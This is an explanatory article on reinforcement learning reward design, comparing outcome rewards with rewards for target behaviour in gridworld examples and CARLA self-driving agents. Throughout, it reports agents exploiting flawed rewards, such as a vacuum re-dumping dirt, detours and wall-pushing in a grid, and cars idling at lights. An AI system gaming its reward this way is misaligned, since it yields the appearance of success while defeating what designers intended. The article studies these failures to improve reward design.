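# Reward functions that teach target behaviour instead of task success

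## What is a reward function supposed to say?

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program learns by trial and error which actions earn it the most reward. A reward function is the rule, often written by hand, that computes this reward as a number from what has just happened. The designer can make the number measure what the program achieved, such as a won game or a finished journey, or how closely the program behaved as the designer thinks it should. Hand-built rewards for self-driving cars mostly score behaviour, such as holding a target speed and keeping to a target path. Such rewards can make learning faster, but the standard textbooks on artificial intelligence and on reinforcement learning both advise against them.

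### States, actions and returns

The agent is the program that learns, and its environment is everything it cannot change at will. *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Sutton and Barto's (2018) reinforcement learning textbook, describes their interaction as a loop. At each time step, the agent receives a state, which describes its situation, such as a chess position or a cell in a grid. It then picks an action. One step later, the environment returns a reward and a new state, and the loop repeats. The agent chooses actions using its policy, which gives the probability of each action in each state. Learning means changing the policy in response to the rewards.

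The agent maximises its total reward over time, so an action that earns nothing now can still be the best one. Many tasks have a natural end, and researchers call one run from start to end an episode. In the simplest case the return of an episode is the sum of its rewards, where T is the last step:

G = R₁ + R₂ + … + R_T

Chance usually plays some part, so the algorithm looks for the policy with the highest expected return, meaning the average over many episodes.

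Other tasks go on without end, and a plain sum could then grow for ever. The usual remedy is discounting, which gives later rewards less weight:

G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

The discount rate γ lies between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.9, the tenth reward counts for 39% of its full value, and an endless stream of +1 rewards adds up to 10. At γ = 0, only the next reward matters. Many algorithms also keep a value function, which estimates the return the agent can expect from each state.

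The main difference between this loop and supervised learning is that nothing in the loop gives the agent the right answer, whereas each supervised training example is labelled with the correct output. Barto and Dietterich, in *Reinforcement Learning and its Relationship to Supervised Learning*, compare the agent to someone walking around with a mobile phone in an area of poor coverage. The signal bars show how good reception is at the current spot, but not where the best spot is or which way to walk next. In a supervised version of the task, somebody would tell the caller where reception is best in a number of example places.

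A reward measures how good an action was, whereas a label identifies the right action, so a learner with labels can skip the search for it. Barto and Dietterich point out that being the better of two spots is a relative property, so the caller has to visit both to find out which is better.

### Outcomes and target behaviour

An outcome reward measures what the agent achieved. Sutton and Barto give chess as the natural case, with a reward of +1 for a win, −1 for a loss, and 0 for a draw and for every position before the end. A target-behaviour reward scores how close the agent came to behaviour the designer chose in advance, such as controlling the centre of the chessboard. One way to tell the two apart is by what the designer needs to know. The rules of chess are enough to score a win, but scoring control of the centre also requires a view about how to play well.

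Whether a reward targets the result or the behaviour is a separate question from whether it is dense, arriving at nearly every step, or sparse, arriving rarely, though the two are easily confused. The reward for winning at chess is sparse, but many outcome rewards are dense. Sutton and Barto mention a vat of bacteria whose reward is the moment-by-moment rate at which it produces a useful chemical, and a walking robot that earns reward on each step in proportion to its forward motion. Target-behaviour rewards can also be sparse, since a point for castling can arrive only once in a game. The frequency of a reward affects how quickly an agent finds out that it is doing well, whether "doing well" means achieving the result or following the designer's idea of how to get there.

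The line between outcome and behaviour is not always sharp, because it depends on what the designer wants as well as on the formula. Sutton and Barto describe a robot arm that earns +1 for each object it picks up and places, minus a small penalty for jerky motion. The penalty measures part of the outcome if the designer wants smooth motion for its own sake, but it is guidance on behaviour if the designer only believes that smooth arms drop fewer objects. Driving has many such cases because nobody has written a complete definition of a good drive.

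### The textbook rule

In *Intelligent Agents*, a chapter of their textbook on artificial intelligence, Russell and Norvig advise designers to score what they want in the environment, not how they think the agent should behave. In their example, a robot vacuum cleaner is scored on the amount of dirt it cleans up in an eight-hour shift. The robot can maximise this score by cleaning up the dirt, dumping it back on the floor and cleaning it up again. Russell and Norvig suggest instead awarding a point for each clean square at each time step. A square then earns nothing for as long as it stays dirty, so the robot no longer gains by dumping dirt.

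Sutton and Barto give almost the same rule, using chess as their example. They would reward a program only for winning, not for taking pieces or holding the centre, because the program might find a way to take pieces while losing the game. They describe the reward as communicating "what you want achieved, not how you want it achieved". Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, cite both textbooks and add that any exception needs a thoughtful justification. They also separate the true reward, which expresses what the designer wants, from any shaping reward added to help the agent learn.

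An outcome reward can follow the rule and still be wrong. In one of Sutton and Barto's exercises, a designer gives a maze robot +1 for escaping and 0 at all other times, with no discounting. The robot shows no improvement. Escaping in ten steps and escaping in ten thousand both return 1, so the reward doesn't favour faster escapes, which the designer wanted. Giving −1 for every step before the exit fixes this, as does discounting, which shrinks the +1 with every step of delay.

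Sutton and Barto say in a footnote that knowledge about how to play chess or leave a maze is better put in the initial policy or the initial value function than in the reward. A designer could start a chess program with a policy that already favours the centre of the board, or with value estimates that rate such positions highly, and still reward only winning. This is safer because learning revises the policy and the value estimates but never the reward, which the algorithm uses to judge everything else. The agent can therefore unlearn a mistaken hint in the starting policy, provided it still tries other moves now and then, whereas the same mistake in the reward would remain.

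### A goal five cells away

In the lecture slides *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, Knox tests the rule on a very simple task. An agent on a grid can move one cell north, south, east or west, and it should reach a goal cell in the shortest average time. The episode ends at the goal, and there is no discounting. Knox calls a reward function aligned if it ranks possible results in the same order as the person who wants the task done, and he offers three candidates.

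A numerical example of the candidate reward functions uses a grid with a single row of eleven cells. The agent starts in the middle, and the goal is five cells away at the east end. Moves north or south hit a wall and leave the agent in place. For the two candidates that depend on direction, the designer labels "east" as the move towards the goal in every cell.

**A time penalty** gives −1 for every step until the goal. Walking straight there takes five steps and returns −5. Taking one step back first makes the trip seven steps and returns −7. The return is the negative of the number of steps, so anything that raises it also shortens the trip. This dense outcome reward is the candidate that Knox calls aligned.

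A **direction bonus** gives the agent +1 for every step towards the goal and 0 otherwise. It rewards detours, though it appears to encourage walking straight to the goal. The straight walk takes five steps and earns 5. If the agent takes one step back, it needs six steps towards the goal and earns 6, and each further detour adds another point. Knox asks whether an agent that maximises this return will ever finish, and with no limit on episode length it won't. With a limit of 100 steps, an agent that walks to the cell next to the goal and then shuttles back and forth collects 52 points, roughly ten times what it would get for walking straight there. A designer could try to fix this by penalising steps backwards, which leads towards potential-based shaping, a method with a proof behind it.

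Because the extra points arrive late, discounting can remove the incentive to take detours, but only if it is severe. An agent next to the goal earns 1 immediately by stepping in. If it steps back first and then walks in, it earns nothing, then γ, then γ². The detour earns more when γ + γ² is greater than 1, which happens when γ is above about 0.62. A lower γ stops the detours, but the tenth reward then counts for little more than 1% of its face value, and an agent that discounts so heavily is not much use for long tasks.

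**An error penalty** gives −1 for every step that is not towards the goal and 0 otherwise. The straight walk returns 0 and the detour returns −1. Dithering lowers the return, so the best policy is to walk straight to the goal. If the agent ends up behaving perfectly, this reward works as well as the time penalty.

Knox still classes the error penalty as misaligned. One weakness is that it can rank two imperfect trips in the wrong order. Bumping into a wall wastes one step, while stepping back wastes two because the agent has to return to the cell it left, but the penalty subtracts 1 for either. A trip with three bumps takes eight steps and returns −3, while a trip with two steps back takes nine steps and returns −2, so the slower trip scores higher. This might not matter much in practice if the agent learns the task completely.

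The larger weakness is that the reward depends on the labels. Knox asks what happens if the goal moves, or if the designer misunderstood which actions lead to it. Suppose the goal moves to the west end of the row and nobody updates the labels, so "east" still counts as correct everywhere. The agent then trains again from scratch, with a limit of 100 steps.

| What the agent does | Time penalty | Direction bonus | Error penalty |
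|---|---|---|---|
| Goal in the east: walks straight to it | −5 | 5 | 0 |
| Goal in the east: one step back, then walks to it | −7 | 6 | −1 |
| Goal in the west: walks straight to it | −5 | 0 | −5 |
| Goal in the west: walks east and pushes against the wall until time runs out | −100 | 100 | 0 |

Under the time penalty, the agent learns the new route, and the only change to the reward is where the episode ends. Under the error penalty, an agent that reaches the goal gets −5, while an agent that spends the whole episode pushing against the east wall gets a perfect score. More training would only make the agent better at pushing against the wall. Russell and Norvig describe similar behaviour in the dung beetle, which fetches a ball of dung to plug the entrance of its nest. If the ball disappears on the way, the beetle continues to the nest and makes the same plugging motions without it.

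The same wrong belief does far less harm in the agent's starting policy, where Sutton and Barto recommend putting such beliefs. If the agent starts with a policy that goes east nine times out of ten and the time penalty stays in place, the first episodes after the goal moves go badly. But the runs that happen to drift west end sooner and earn higher returns, so the policy shifts west.

People use direction labels mostly because they save time. In the original task, an agent that moves at random needs 160 steps on average to reach the goal for the first time, and every step brings −1, whatever its direction. The direction bonus and the error penalty distinguish good moves from bad ones starting with the first step. A real drive lasts minutes or hours, and much of its worth becomes clear only at the end. Knox and colleagues think this difficulty is part of what makes shaping so tempting in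 driving.

That speed depends on information the designer supplies. For the time penalty, the designer only needs to know where the goal is. For the other two, the designer has to judge all forty combinations of cell and move, which more or less means solving the task. *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Devidze, 2024) studies a setting in which an expert already has the optimal policy and designs rewards that lead the agent to it faster. In other tasks, the best available expert is wrong about some of the moves. Barto and Dietterich recall that human backgammon players changed how they played certain positions after studying what TD-Gammon had learned by reinforcement. A reward for playing like the experts of the day would have marked the program's moves in those positions as mistakes. So for any reward that scores behaviour, it is worth asking whose knowledge it relies on,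 and whether that person knows the task well enough that the agent has nothing left to discover.

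## What do hand-built driving rewards pay for?

Most of the driving knowledge in a hand-built reward comes from rules that the designer has programmed. At every moment, these rules calculate how fast the car should be going and where on the road it should be, and the reward depends on how closely the car matches. Researchers have published many of these rewards with all their coefficients, so anyone can calculate how much each term contributes over a drive. Most of the examples below come from CARLA, an open-source simulator of city traffic. It records the exact position of every vehicle and pedestrian and the state of every traffic light, so the rules can use information that the learning agent may never see.

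### Paying by the metre

Dosovitskiy, Ros and colleagues (2017), in *CARLA*, introduced the simulator together with three sample drivers, one of which learned by reinforcement. Its reward at each step t has five terms:

rₜ = 1000(dₜ₋₁ − dₜ) + 0.05(vₜ − vₜ₋₁) − 0.00002(cₜ − cₜ₋₁) − 2(sₜ − sₜ₋₁) − 2(oₜ − oₜ₋₁)

Here d is the distance left to the goal in kilometres, v is the speed in km/h, and c is the damage from collisions. The terms s and o are the shares of the car that overlap the sidewalk and the opposite lane. A kilometre of progress earns 1,000 points, or one point per metre.

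Every term measures a change since the previous step, and most of these changes cancel over an episode. A car that accelerates from rest to 40 km/h earns 2 points for its speed and loses them when it stops. Holding a steady speed earns nothing by itself. A car also loses 2 points when it drives fully onto the sidewalk and regains them when it drives off. Without discounting, a 770-metre trip therefore earns about 770 points at any speed if the car arrives undamaged.

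The 2017 reward is therefore mostly a dense outcome reward. Its lane term is less clear-cut. Knox and colleagues class the penalty for overlapping the opposite lane as shaping, and a careful driver may indeed have to cross the line to get around an obstacle. But the term is worth at most 2 points, while distance is worth hundreds.

The weight on collision damage looks tiny, but its effect depends on the unit of damage. Knox and colleagues describe damage as a number between 0 and 1. On that scale, wrecking the car would reduce the reward as much as losing a fiftieth of a millimetre of progress. Dosovitskiy and colleagues describe damage as cumulative impact and suggest that a large penalty may explain why their agent hit few pedestrians, so their scale probably goes much higher. On either scale, a collision also ended the training episode, so the car earned no reward for the remaining distance.

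### A desired speed and a desired path

Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde (2019), in *End-to-End Model-Free Reinforcement Learning for Urban Driving using Implicit Affordances*, trained an agent to drive from a single front camera and won the camera-only track of a CARLA competition with it. Their reward compares the car with a desired speed, a desired position and a desired rotation. Knox and colleagues, who wrote to several designers to fill gaps in the published descriptions, give the formula:

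r = r_speed + 0.5 r_position + 0.5 r_rotation

- r_speed = 1 − |v − v_desired| / 40, with speeds in km/h
- r_position = −x / 2, where x is the distance from the path in metres
- r_rotation = −θ / 10, but never below −1, where θ is the angle between the car and the path in degrees

In turns, the rotation term divides the angle by 25, which makes it more lenient. A car earns the maximum reward of 1 per step when it moves at the desired speed, in the middle of its lane and pointing along it.

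On an open road the desired speed is 40 km/h. As the car nears a red light, a rule lowers the desired speed in proportion to the remaining distance, down to zero, and restores it to 40 km/h when the light turns green. The same rule applies behind a vehicle, a cyclist or a pedestrian. The rule therefore determines when the car should brake and how gradually, and the agent earns the most reward by driving at the desired speed.

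The path comes from CARLA's map, which supplies a chain of waypoints along the middle of each lane. The training program puts the car on a random waypoint, follows the chain and picks a random turn at each junction. The agent receives each turn as an instruction, such as left or straight on. There is no destination, so there is no reward for arriving. The drive continues until the car hits something, runs a red light, strays more than two metres from the path or gets stuck for no reason. Each of these ends the episode with the same 1-point penalty, whether the car hit a pedestrian or drifted out of its lane.

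Toromanoff and colleagues added the rotation term after they saw trained agents weave from side to side. The position term had penalised weaving only slightly. A car that swings 20 centimetres to either side of the centre in a smooth wave is about 13 centimetres off on average, which lowers its reward by roughly 0.03 per step out of a possible 1.

### What the speed rule taught

Toromanoff and colleagues also measured how much the speed and rotation targets matter. They trained agents with altered rewards in one simulated town for 20 million steps each, or about 20 days of driving. They then tested every agent ten times on each of ten routes. Each route had ten junctions, and the tests included varying weather and pedestrians crossing the road.

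| Reward | Junctions crossed | Traffic lights passed legally | Pedestrians passed without collision | Average angle to the road |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three targets | 75.8% | 98.3% | 81.6% | 0.84° |
| No rotation term | 64.7% | 99% | 77.7% | 1.39° |
| Desired speed fixed at 40 km/h | 50.3% | 31% | 42% | 1.51° |

The agent with the fixed desired speed hardly learned to brake. It passed only slightly more lights legally than a driver who ignored them would have, since lights in the simulator are green about a quarter of the time. It also hit more than half the pedestrians in its way.

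During training, this agent still lost 1 point and the rest of the episode whenever it crashed or ran a red light. A perfect learner would have stopped at the light, because waiting gives 0 reward per step and lets the agent collect more reward later, while running the light gives −1 and ends the episode. But with a fixed target, braking immediately reduces the reward by up to 1 point per step, and the benefit comes only after the light changes. After twenty million steps, the agent still had not learned that waiting was worthwhile. The agent with all three targets didn't need to learn this, because its falling target speed rewarded braking immediately.

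The effect of the rotation term is harder to judge, because how the agent controlled the wheel mattered at least as much. Another agent trained with all three targets chose changes in steering instead of steering angles. It wobbled more, at 1.64°, than the agent trained without the rotation term, and crossed about as few junctions.

### Roach and the Autopilot's rules

Zhang, Liniger and colleagues (2021), in *End-to-End Urban Driving by Imitating a Reinforcement Learning Coach*, adapted this reward for Roach, an agent that produces demonstrations for other driving programs to copy. Roach drives from a map-like view from above, which the simulator draws from exact data. Its reward is the sum of five terms:

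- **Speed:** 1 − |v − v_desired| / 6, with speeds in metres per second
- **Position:** −0.5 for every metre from the centre line of the route
- **Rotation:** −1 for every radian (about 57 degrees) between the car and the route
- **Action:** −0.1 whenever the steering changes by more than 0.01 from one step to the next, on a scale from −1 to 1
- **Terminal:** −1 for straying more than 3.5 metres from the route or standing still for more than 90 seconds, and −1 − v for a collision or for running a red light or stop sign

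Zhang and colleagues made the penalty for infractions grow with the car's speed, to discourage infractions at high speed. A crash at the maximum target speed of 6 metres per second (about 22 km/h) loses the car 7 points. The car gets no reward for reaching its destination, because the training program then picks a new one.

A standard route-finding algorithm supplies Roach's path. Its desired speed depends on the hazard detector in the CARLA Autopilot, a simple rule-based driver. The detector checks for vehicles, pedestrians, red lights and stop signs ahead. Roach's desired speed is 6 metres per second when the road is clear, and when the detector finds a hazard, it falls in proportion to its distance, down to zero. The Autopilot also follows a precomputed route at a target speed of 6 metres per second, but it makes an emergency stop whenever the detector reports a hazard. So Roach earns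 the most from the speed and path terms by driving much as the Autopilot does, but with smoother braking.

Zhang and colleagues write in their appendix that the speed term helps training substantially but has faults. On multi-lane freeways, Roach slows down for vehicles in neighbouring lanes because the detector treated them as obstacles during training. Roach also tends to crash after right turns, because the detector covers a sector of only about 40 degrees and misses vehicles and pedestrians to the right, so the desired speed stays high when the car should slow down. Zhang and colleagues recommend either a better detector or a less artificial reward that uses no rule-based detection.

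Roach still outperformed the Autopilot in the paper's tests. It could do so because the reward leaves the steering and pedals to the agent and the terminal penalty applies to every collision, including those the detector did not predict.

Some of Roach's guidance lies outside the reward. After the car collides or runs a red light, the training algorithm nudges the policy towards slowing down in the last 100 steps of the episode. If the car stood still for too long, it nudges the policy towards accelerating instead. These adjustments change the policy directly, which is closer to where Sutton and Barto would put a designer's knowledge.

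### A drive of sixty seconds

Both agents act ten times a second, so a one-minute drive has 600 steps. The table shows how much each reward would add or subtract over that minute if a single condition held throughout. The figures assume ordinary lane-following and no discounting.

| Over 600 steps | Toromanoff and colleagues | Roach |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly at the desired speed | +600 | +600 |
| Speed off target by 10% of the maximum | −60 | −60 |
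| 20 cm from the centre of the path | −30 | −60 |
| 1° away from the direction of the path | −30 | −10 |
| Steering adjusted at every step | no such term | −60 |
| Penalty for one crash | −1 | −1 to −7 |
| Arriving at a destination | 0 | 0 |

The reward function of Toromanoff and colleagues gives positive reward only for speed. Driving at 36 km/h for a minute on an open road, where the target is 40, reduces the total reward by 60 times the crash penalty. Driving 20 centimetres from the middle of the lane for a minute reduces it by 30 times the crash penalty.

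These ratios understate how much reward a car loses by crashing, because a crash also ends the episode and the car can't earn anything afterwards. A car that drives perfectly for 30 seconds and then crashes returns 300 − 1 = 299, compared with 600 for finishing the minute. Of the 301 points it loses, 300 are speed reward it could have collected in the remaining 30 seconds, and 1 is the crash penalty. Near the end of the minute, the same crash would lose it little more than the penalty.

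Neither set-up limits training drives to a minute; each drive continues until something goes wrong. With the discount factor of 0.99 that both use, an endless stream of perfect steps is worth 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100 points. An excellent driver who crashes therefore loses up to 101 points under the reward of Toromanoff and colleagues and up to 107 under Roach's. Most of the deterrent is lost future reward, which makes up about 99% of the first figure and 93% of the second.

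This threat only works on an agent that expects to do well. A beginner averaging 0.1 points per step can expect about 10 points in future, so it has a tenth as much to lose as an agent averaging 1 point per step. If a car is far from its path and pointing well away from it, its rewards can be negative. It might then lose more by driving back to the lane than by ending the episode for a penalty of 1.

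These rewards also depend little on getting anywhere. A car driving at 40 km/h covers 667 metres in a minute and earns 600 points from Toromanoff and colleagues' speed term. A car that spends the minute stopped at a red light also earns 600, because its desired speed is zero. The 2017 CARLA reward would give the moving car about 667 points for distance and the stationary car none. Rewarding a car for standing still matters in practice, since some agents trained on Roach's reward learn to wait at green lights.

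### Hand-written rules as the teacher

Some hand-built driving rewards use handcrafted rules to compute the desired speed, position and orientation, much as a rule-based planner would to drive the car. The agent earns reward for reproducing such a planner's decisions, which is why *CaRL* (Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues, 2025) calls these rewards "reminiscent of imitation learning". In some other rewards, human labels supply the desired state directly.

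Knox and colleagues had made the same observation four years earlier. They called the reward of Toromanoff and colleagues "somewhat supervisory" because it rewards the agent for matching a target speed for each context and staying close to a precomputed path. They also noted that the agent doesn't have the information behind these targets at test time. The speed rule gets the state of the traffic light and the position of obstacles from the simulator, while the agent has to learn to recognise both in a camera image. The rule already specifies how the agent should respond to them.

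The comparison with imitation fits the speed and path terms better than the rest of the reward. Detecting a collision, for example, requires no theory of good driving. But over a successful minute, nearly all the points come from matching the planner's speed, and most of the deductions come from leaving its path.

### How common are these terms?

Knox and colleagues examined 19 papers on reinforcement learning for driving, mostly from leading robotics and machine learning venues. They were confident that 13 of the rewards included shaping and four did not, and they considered the other two arguable. They admit that the classification is subjective when a paper doesn't separate the true reward from its guidance. The 13 rewards also vary widely in how much shaping they contain. The 2017 CARLA reward is included because of its small lane penalty, while the reward of Toromanoff and colleagues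 consists almost entirely of targets.

The most common example on Knox and colleagues' list is a penalty for leaving the centre of the lane, which appears in four papers. Others penalise changing lanes, not steering straight, or having the turn signal on. One reward gives 0.5 for overtaking another vehicle and takes away 0.25 for each lane change. Pulling out and back in therefore cancels the bonus, so overtaking is worthwhile only for the extra speed. Each of these terms describes something good drivers often do, but Knox and colleagues point out that it is easy to think of situations where it would be wrong. For example, a driver should sometimes change lanes to get away from an unpredictable pedestrian.

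One of the four unshaped rewards is for crossing a single intersection with a blocked view. The agent gets +1 for reaching the far side, −10 for a collision and −0.01 for every step. This is a plain outcome reward, but the episode lasts at most a minute and the agent has only one goal.

Designers have tended to add terms to longer tasks. *Interpretable End-to-end Urban Autonomous Driving with Latent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) has a reward with seven:

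r = 200 r_collision + v + 10 r_fast + r_out − 5α² + 0.2 r_lat − 0.1

The reward at each step is the car's forward speed v in metres per second, minus 200 for a collision, 10 for driving above 8 metres per second and 1 for being outside its lane. Smaller terms penalise the steering angle α and sideways acceleration, and a constant −0.1 discourages standing still. The collision penalty is much larger than the 1 point Toromanoff and colleagues use, but the reward for driving is also larger. At 8 metres per second the car receives 7.9 per step, so a collision cancels the reward from about 25 steps, and the car also loses whatever it would have received later.

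*Enhance Sample Efficiency and Robustness of End-to-end Urban Autonomous Driving* (2022) extends this formula to nine terms. One new term subtracts the distance from the lane centre. The other subtracts 10 whenever the vehicle ahead is less than 8 metres away, measured centre to centre, and the car is pressing its brake to less than 0.7 of the maximum. The designer has therefore specified the pedal position as well as the driving style. According to the paper, the penalty for leaving the lane is only 1 because the car tended to wait for the episode to run out when the penalty was too heavy.

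*A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Delavari, Khanzada and Kwon, 2025) covers around 100 papers that use CARLA and lists lane deviation among the most common performance measures, along with success rate and collision rate. So researchers often use closeness to the lane centre both to train driving agents and to evaluate them. An agent trained with a reward for staying near the lane centre will tend to score well on lane deviation whether or not it drives better.

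### Why designers pay for behaviour

Jaeger and colleagues argue for dropping all these terms, but they also explain the practical reason designers added them. Early driving agents learned from simple rewards, such as forward speed with an end to the episode after any infraction. That worked on empty roads. Several groups then reported that such rewards gave too little feedback in traffic with other vehicles and pedestrians, because the agent had to work out which of its earlier actions had led to a crash. A desired speed gives the agent feedback at every step. Jaeger and colleagues credit Toromanoff and colleagues with the first planning policy trained from scratch by reinforcement learning in the reactive traffic of the CARLA leaderboard, a public driving benchmark. Later leading CARLA agents, including Roach, adopted the general design.

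The 2017 results make the designers' concern understandable. Toromanoff and colleagues reproduce figures showing that the original reinforcement learning agent completed 89% of straight drives in its training town, but 14% of longer routes and 7% of those with traffic. Their own agent completed 100% in all three categories. But the two agents differed in many ways besides the reward. Dosovitskiy and colleagues blamed their agent's poor results on the brittleness of reinforcement learning, the difficulty of urban driving and the lack of data augmentation, not on the reward. When Toromanoff and colleagues trained networks without first teaching them to recognise roads and traffic lights, the agents crossed fewer than 10% of junctions, even with the detailed reward.

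The agent with the fixed desired speed is stronger evidence, because only the speed target changed. Its reward came close to simply rewarding progress, and the agent failed to learn to brake. That supports the designers' claim for the algorithm and amount of training they used, but it doesn't show that a simple reward would fail with a different algorithm or far more driving.

Two recent designs deal with the many competing terms differently. In GIGAFLOW, as Jaeger and colleagues describe it, the designers keep several reward components but vary their weights at random during training. The agent receives the current weights as an input and learns a range of driving styles, and the designers choose the weights they want afterwards. Jaeger and colleagues themselves remove the desired speed and the desired position from their reward:

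rₜ = RCₜ × (p₁ × p₂ × …) − T

RCₜ is the percentage of the route that the car completes in this step, so a full route is worth 100 points. Each factor p is normally 1 and drops below 1 while the car breaks a soft rule, such as the speed limit. T is 1 for a collision or a red-light violation and 0 otherwise, and any major infraction ends the episode.

If the route takes a minute, the average reward per step is a sixth of a point, and a car that crashes halfway gets a total of 49. A car stopped at a light gets no reward, whatever the light's colour. The designer still has to supply a route and decide which rules the car should follow, but no longer has to calculate how fast a good driver would go at each moment. Like the 2017 formula, this one rewards distance, but it doesn't give back reward the car has lost. A car that speeds along a stretch of road permanently loses part of the reward for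 that stretch, because it can complete each part of the route only once.

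## When does a reward amount to a supervised label?

A reward for matching a target amounts to a supervised label when the agent can produce the target directly and has no reason to consider later rewards. Reinforcement learning then maximises the negative of the loss that supervised learning minimises. Hand-built driving rewards only partly meet these conditions. Some recent methods for training self-driving cars and language models come much closer, and their designers describe them as imitation.

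### A target speed as regression

Suppose an agent chooses its speed v directly and its reward is minus the distance to a target speed v*, which depends on the situation s:

r = −|v − v*(s)|

At a discount rate γ of 0, only the next reward counts. If the situations also come from a fixed collection, maximising the average reward −|v − v*(s)| means minimising the average error |v − v*(s)|, which is regression, the standard supervised method for predicting a number. The speed term of Toromanoff and colleagues, 1 − |v − v_desired| / 40, gives the same problem, because adding 1 and dividing by 40 don't change which speed is best.

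The choice of distance measure matters as it does in statistics. Suppose the agent can't make out the colour of a distant traffic light, and the target speed is 40 km/h in 70% of such cases and 0 in the rest. The average absolute error at speed v is 0.7(40 − v) + 0.3v, or 28 − 0.4v, so the best choice is 40 km/h. With squared distance, the best choice is the average target, 28 km/h, which is wrong whatever colour the light is.

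The learner never sees v*, yet on average it makes the same corrections as a supervised learner. Suppose it draws its speed from a bell curve with centre μ and spread σ. With squared distance, its expected reward is

−(μ − v*)² − σ²

The slope of this expected reward with respect to μ is −2(μ − v*), the same slope that least-squares regression would follow. Policy gradient methods, which shift a policy in the direction that raises its expected return, estimate that slope from trial and error. A single trial gives little information, whereas a supervised learner is given the target directly. For example, if the reward is the negative absolute distance from the target and the agent gets −10 for trying 30 km/h, the target could be 20 or 40 km/h.

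### A designated action as classification

When the agent picks from a list, such as brake, coast or accelerate, the designer can designate one action a* in each situation and give a reward of 1 for choosing it and 0 otherwise. Write p for the probability that the policy currently gives to a*. The expected reward is then just p. A supervised classifier trained on the same labels would minimise the cross-entropy loss, −log p. The two gradients (the directions in which each method changes the policy) are related by a line of calculus:

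∇p = p × ∇log p

The left side is the policy gradient, and ∇log p is the step that cross-entropy training takes. For a fixed set of situations, the reward and the label therefore move the policy in the same direction in each situation, but the policy gradient is p times the size of the cross-entropy gradient. It is a tenth as large at p = 0.1 and nine-tenths as large at p = 0.9.

Most such policies are networks that score each action and convert the scores into probabilities with the softmax function. The table shows how strongly each method raises the score of the designated action.

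| Current probability of the designated action | Cross-entropy: 1 − p | Policy gradient: p(1 − p) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.0099 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.09 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.09 |

When a policy with a single parameter chooses between two actions, the cross-entropy gradient is nine times larger if the probability p of the right action is 0.1 than if it is 0.9. The expected policy gradient is the same size in both cases, because an agent that rarely tries the right action rarely gets the reward for it. With the same small learning rate, policy gradient takes twice as long as cross-entropy to move p from 0.1 to 0.9, and nearly eight times as long to move it from 0.01 to 0.9.

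Cross-entropy training and training on the reward both produce an agent that always chooses the labelled action (p = 1) if the labels are consistent. They give different results if situations that look identical to the agent have different labels. If the label is "brake" in 70% of them, cross-entropy training produces an agent that brakes 70% of the time, whereas the reward is highest for an agent that always brakes.

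### Copying, whatever it leads to

Even an agent that values future reward gains nothing by looking ahead if every episode has the same length. Over T steps, a reward of 1 per match adds up to at most T, and the agent can get all of it only by taking the designated action every time. Discounting doesn't change this. If the designated action puts the car in a ditch, the agent still earns 1 for taking it, and another 1 for taking the next designated action in the ditch.

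Adding a constant to the reward can change which behaviour is optimal when the agent's behaviour affects how long the episode lasts. On the row of eleven cells from the first section, the direction bonus is 1 point per step higher than the error penalty. In episodes of fixed length, that constant would add the same amount to every trip. But these episodes end at the goal, so the constant rewards the agent for delaying its arrival. Under the error penalty, the best available reward in every cell is 0, so the agent can't raise its total above 0 by making the trip longer or shorter, and copying the labels stays optimal.

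The rewards of Toromanoff and colleagues and of Roach are more than supervised labels insofar as a car that crashes loses its future reward. A good driver should therefore leave its target speed briefly if that prevents a collision.

### What still separates the two

Behaviour cloning trains a learner to copy an expert's recorded actions, so the learner only trains on situations the expert got into. Once it drives by itself, a small mistake can take it into a situation the expert never met, where it makes larger mistakes. Canevaro, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) restate a known bound in *DriveMLP*, which says that a cloned policy with an average error of ε per step can fall short of the expert by up to 2T²ε over T steps. If an expert instead labels the situations the learner visits, the bound is Tε, so doubling the length of the drive doubles the bound instead of quadrupling it. A reinforcement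 learning agent also trains in the situations it gets itself into, and it doesn't need an expert to label them if a formula can score it there.

Because the agent's actions affect which situations it encounters, it also has an incentive, which a cloned policy lacks, to spend time where the target is easy to hit. For example, a driving agent that can't hold a steady 40 km/h but can stand perfectly still gets more reward per step wherever the target speed is zero.

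Another difference is that driving targets usually specify a result, such as a speed or position, and leave the agent to learn which actions produce it. A car a metre to the left of its path has to steer right and then straighten up. When it first turns the wheel, it barely moves sideways, so nearly all of the reward comes later. An agent with γ = 0 would therefore gain little from starting the turn. An agent that controls the steering needs γ above 0 even to follow a given path.

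Outcome rewards also eventually lead to something like supervised learning. Eysenbach, Kumar and Gupta (2020), in *Reinforcement learning is supervised learning on optimized data*, split the problem into finding good data and fitting a policy to it. For example, an agent might keep the best 10% of its attempts and learn to repeat them. They show that the fitting step is the same as behaviour cloning, apart from a constant. The hard part is getting good data. With an outcome reward, the agent has to produce its own examples of good behaviour, whereas a target supplies much of that information in advance.

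### Staying close to a recorded driver

DriveMLP, a small driving network from researchers mostly at Mercedes-Benz, trains by reinforcement learning but takes its reward entirely from human recordings. The simulator replays a recorded scene and hands the agent control of one car. At every step, the reward measures how close that car is to where the human driver was, and how close its speed is to the human's:

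r = 0.7 exp(−d / 3k) + 0.3 exp(−|v − v_expert| / 4)

Here d is the distance between the car and the expert, k is how far the expert moved in that step, and speeds are in metres per second. A car that matches the expert exactly earns 1. If d equals k and the car is 1 metre per second slower than the expert, it earns about 0.74. Dividing by k allows larger errors at higher speeds. The episode ends with a penalty of 1 if the car collides, leaves the road or differs greatly in speed from the expert.

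Canevaro and colleagues describe this as behaviour cloning applied to the car's actual path instead of to single actions. The other vehicles replay their recorded movements whatever the agent does. If they reacted, the agent's deviations would change the scene, and the human's path would no longer be the right one to follow. With a discount factor of 0.7 and one decision per second in training, the agent's horizon is about 3.3 seconds.

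They tested it on nuPlan, a benchmark built from more than 1,500 hours of human driving, which scores planners out of 100 for safety, progress and comfort. When other vehicles reacted to the agent, DriveMLP scored 32.36 after behaviour cloning and 86.51 after training with the reward. That gap exaggerates the general difference between the methods, because DriveMLP received the car's own speed and acceleration as inputs, which Canevaro and colleagues found to harm cloned planners. The best planner designed for imitation scored 83.31, about three points below the reward-trained DriveMLP, and the two were level when other vehicles did not react.

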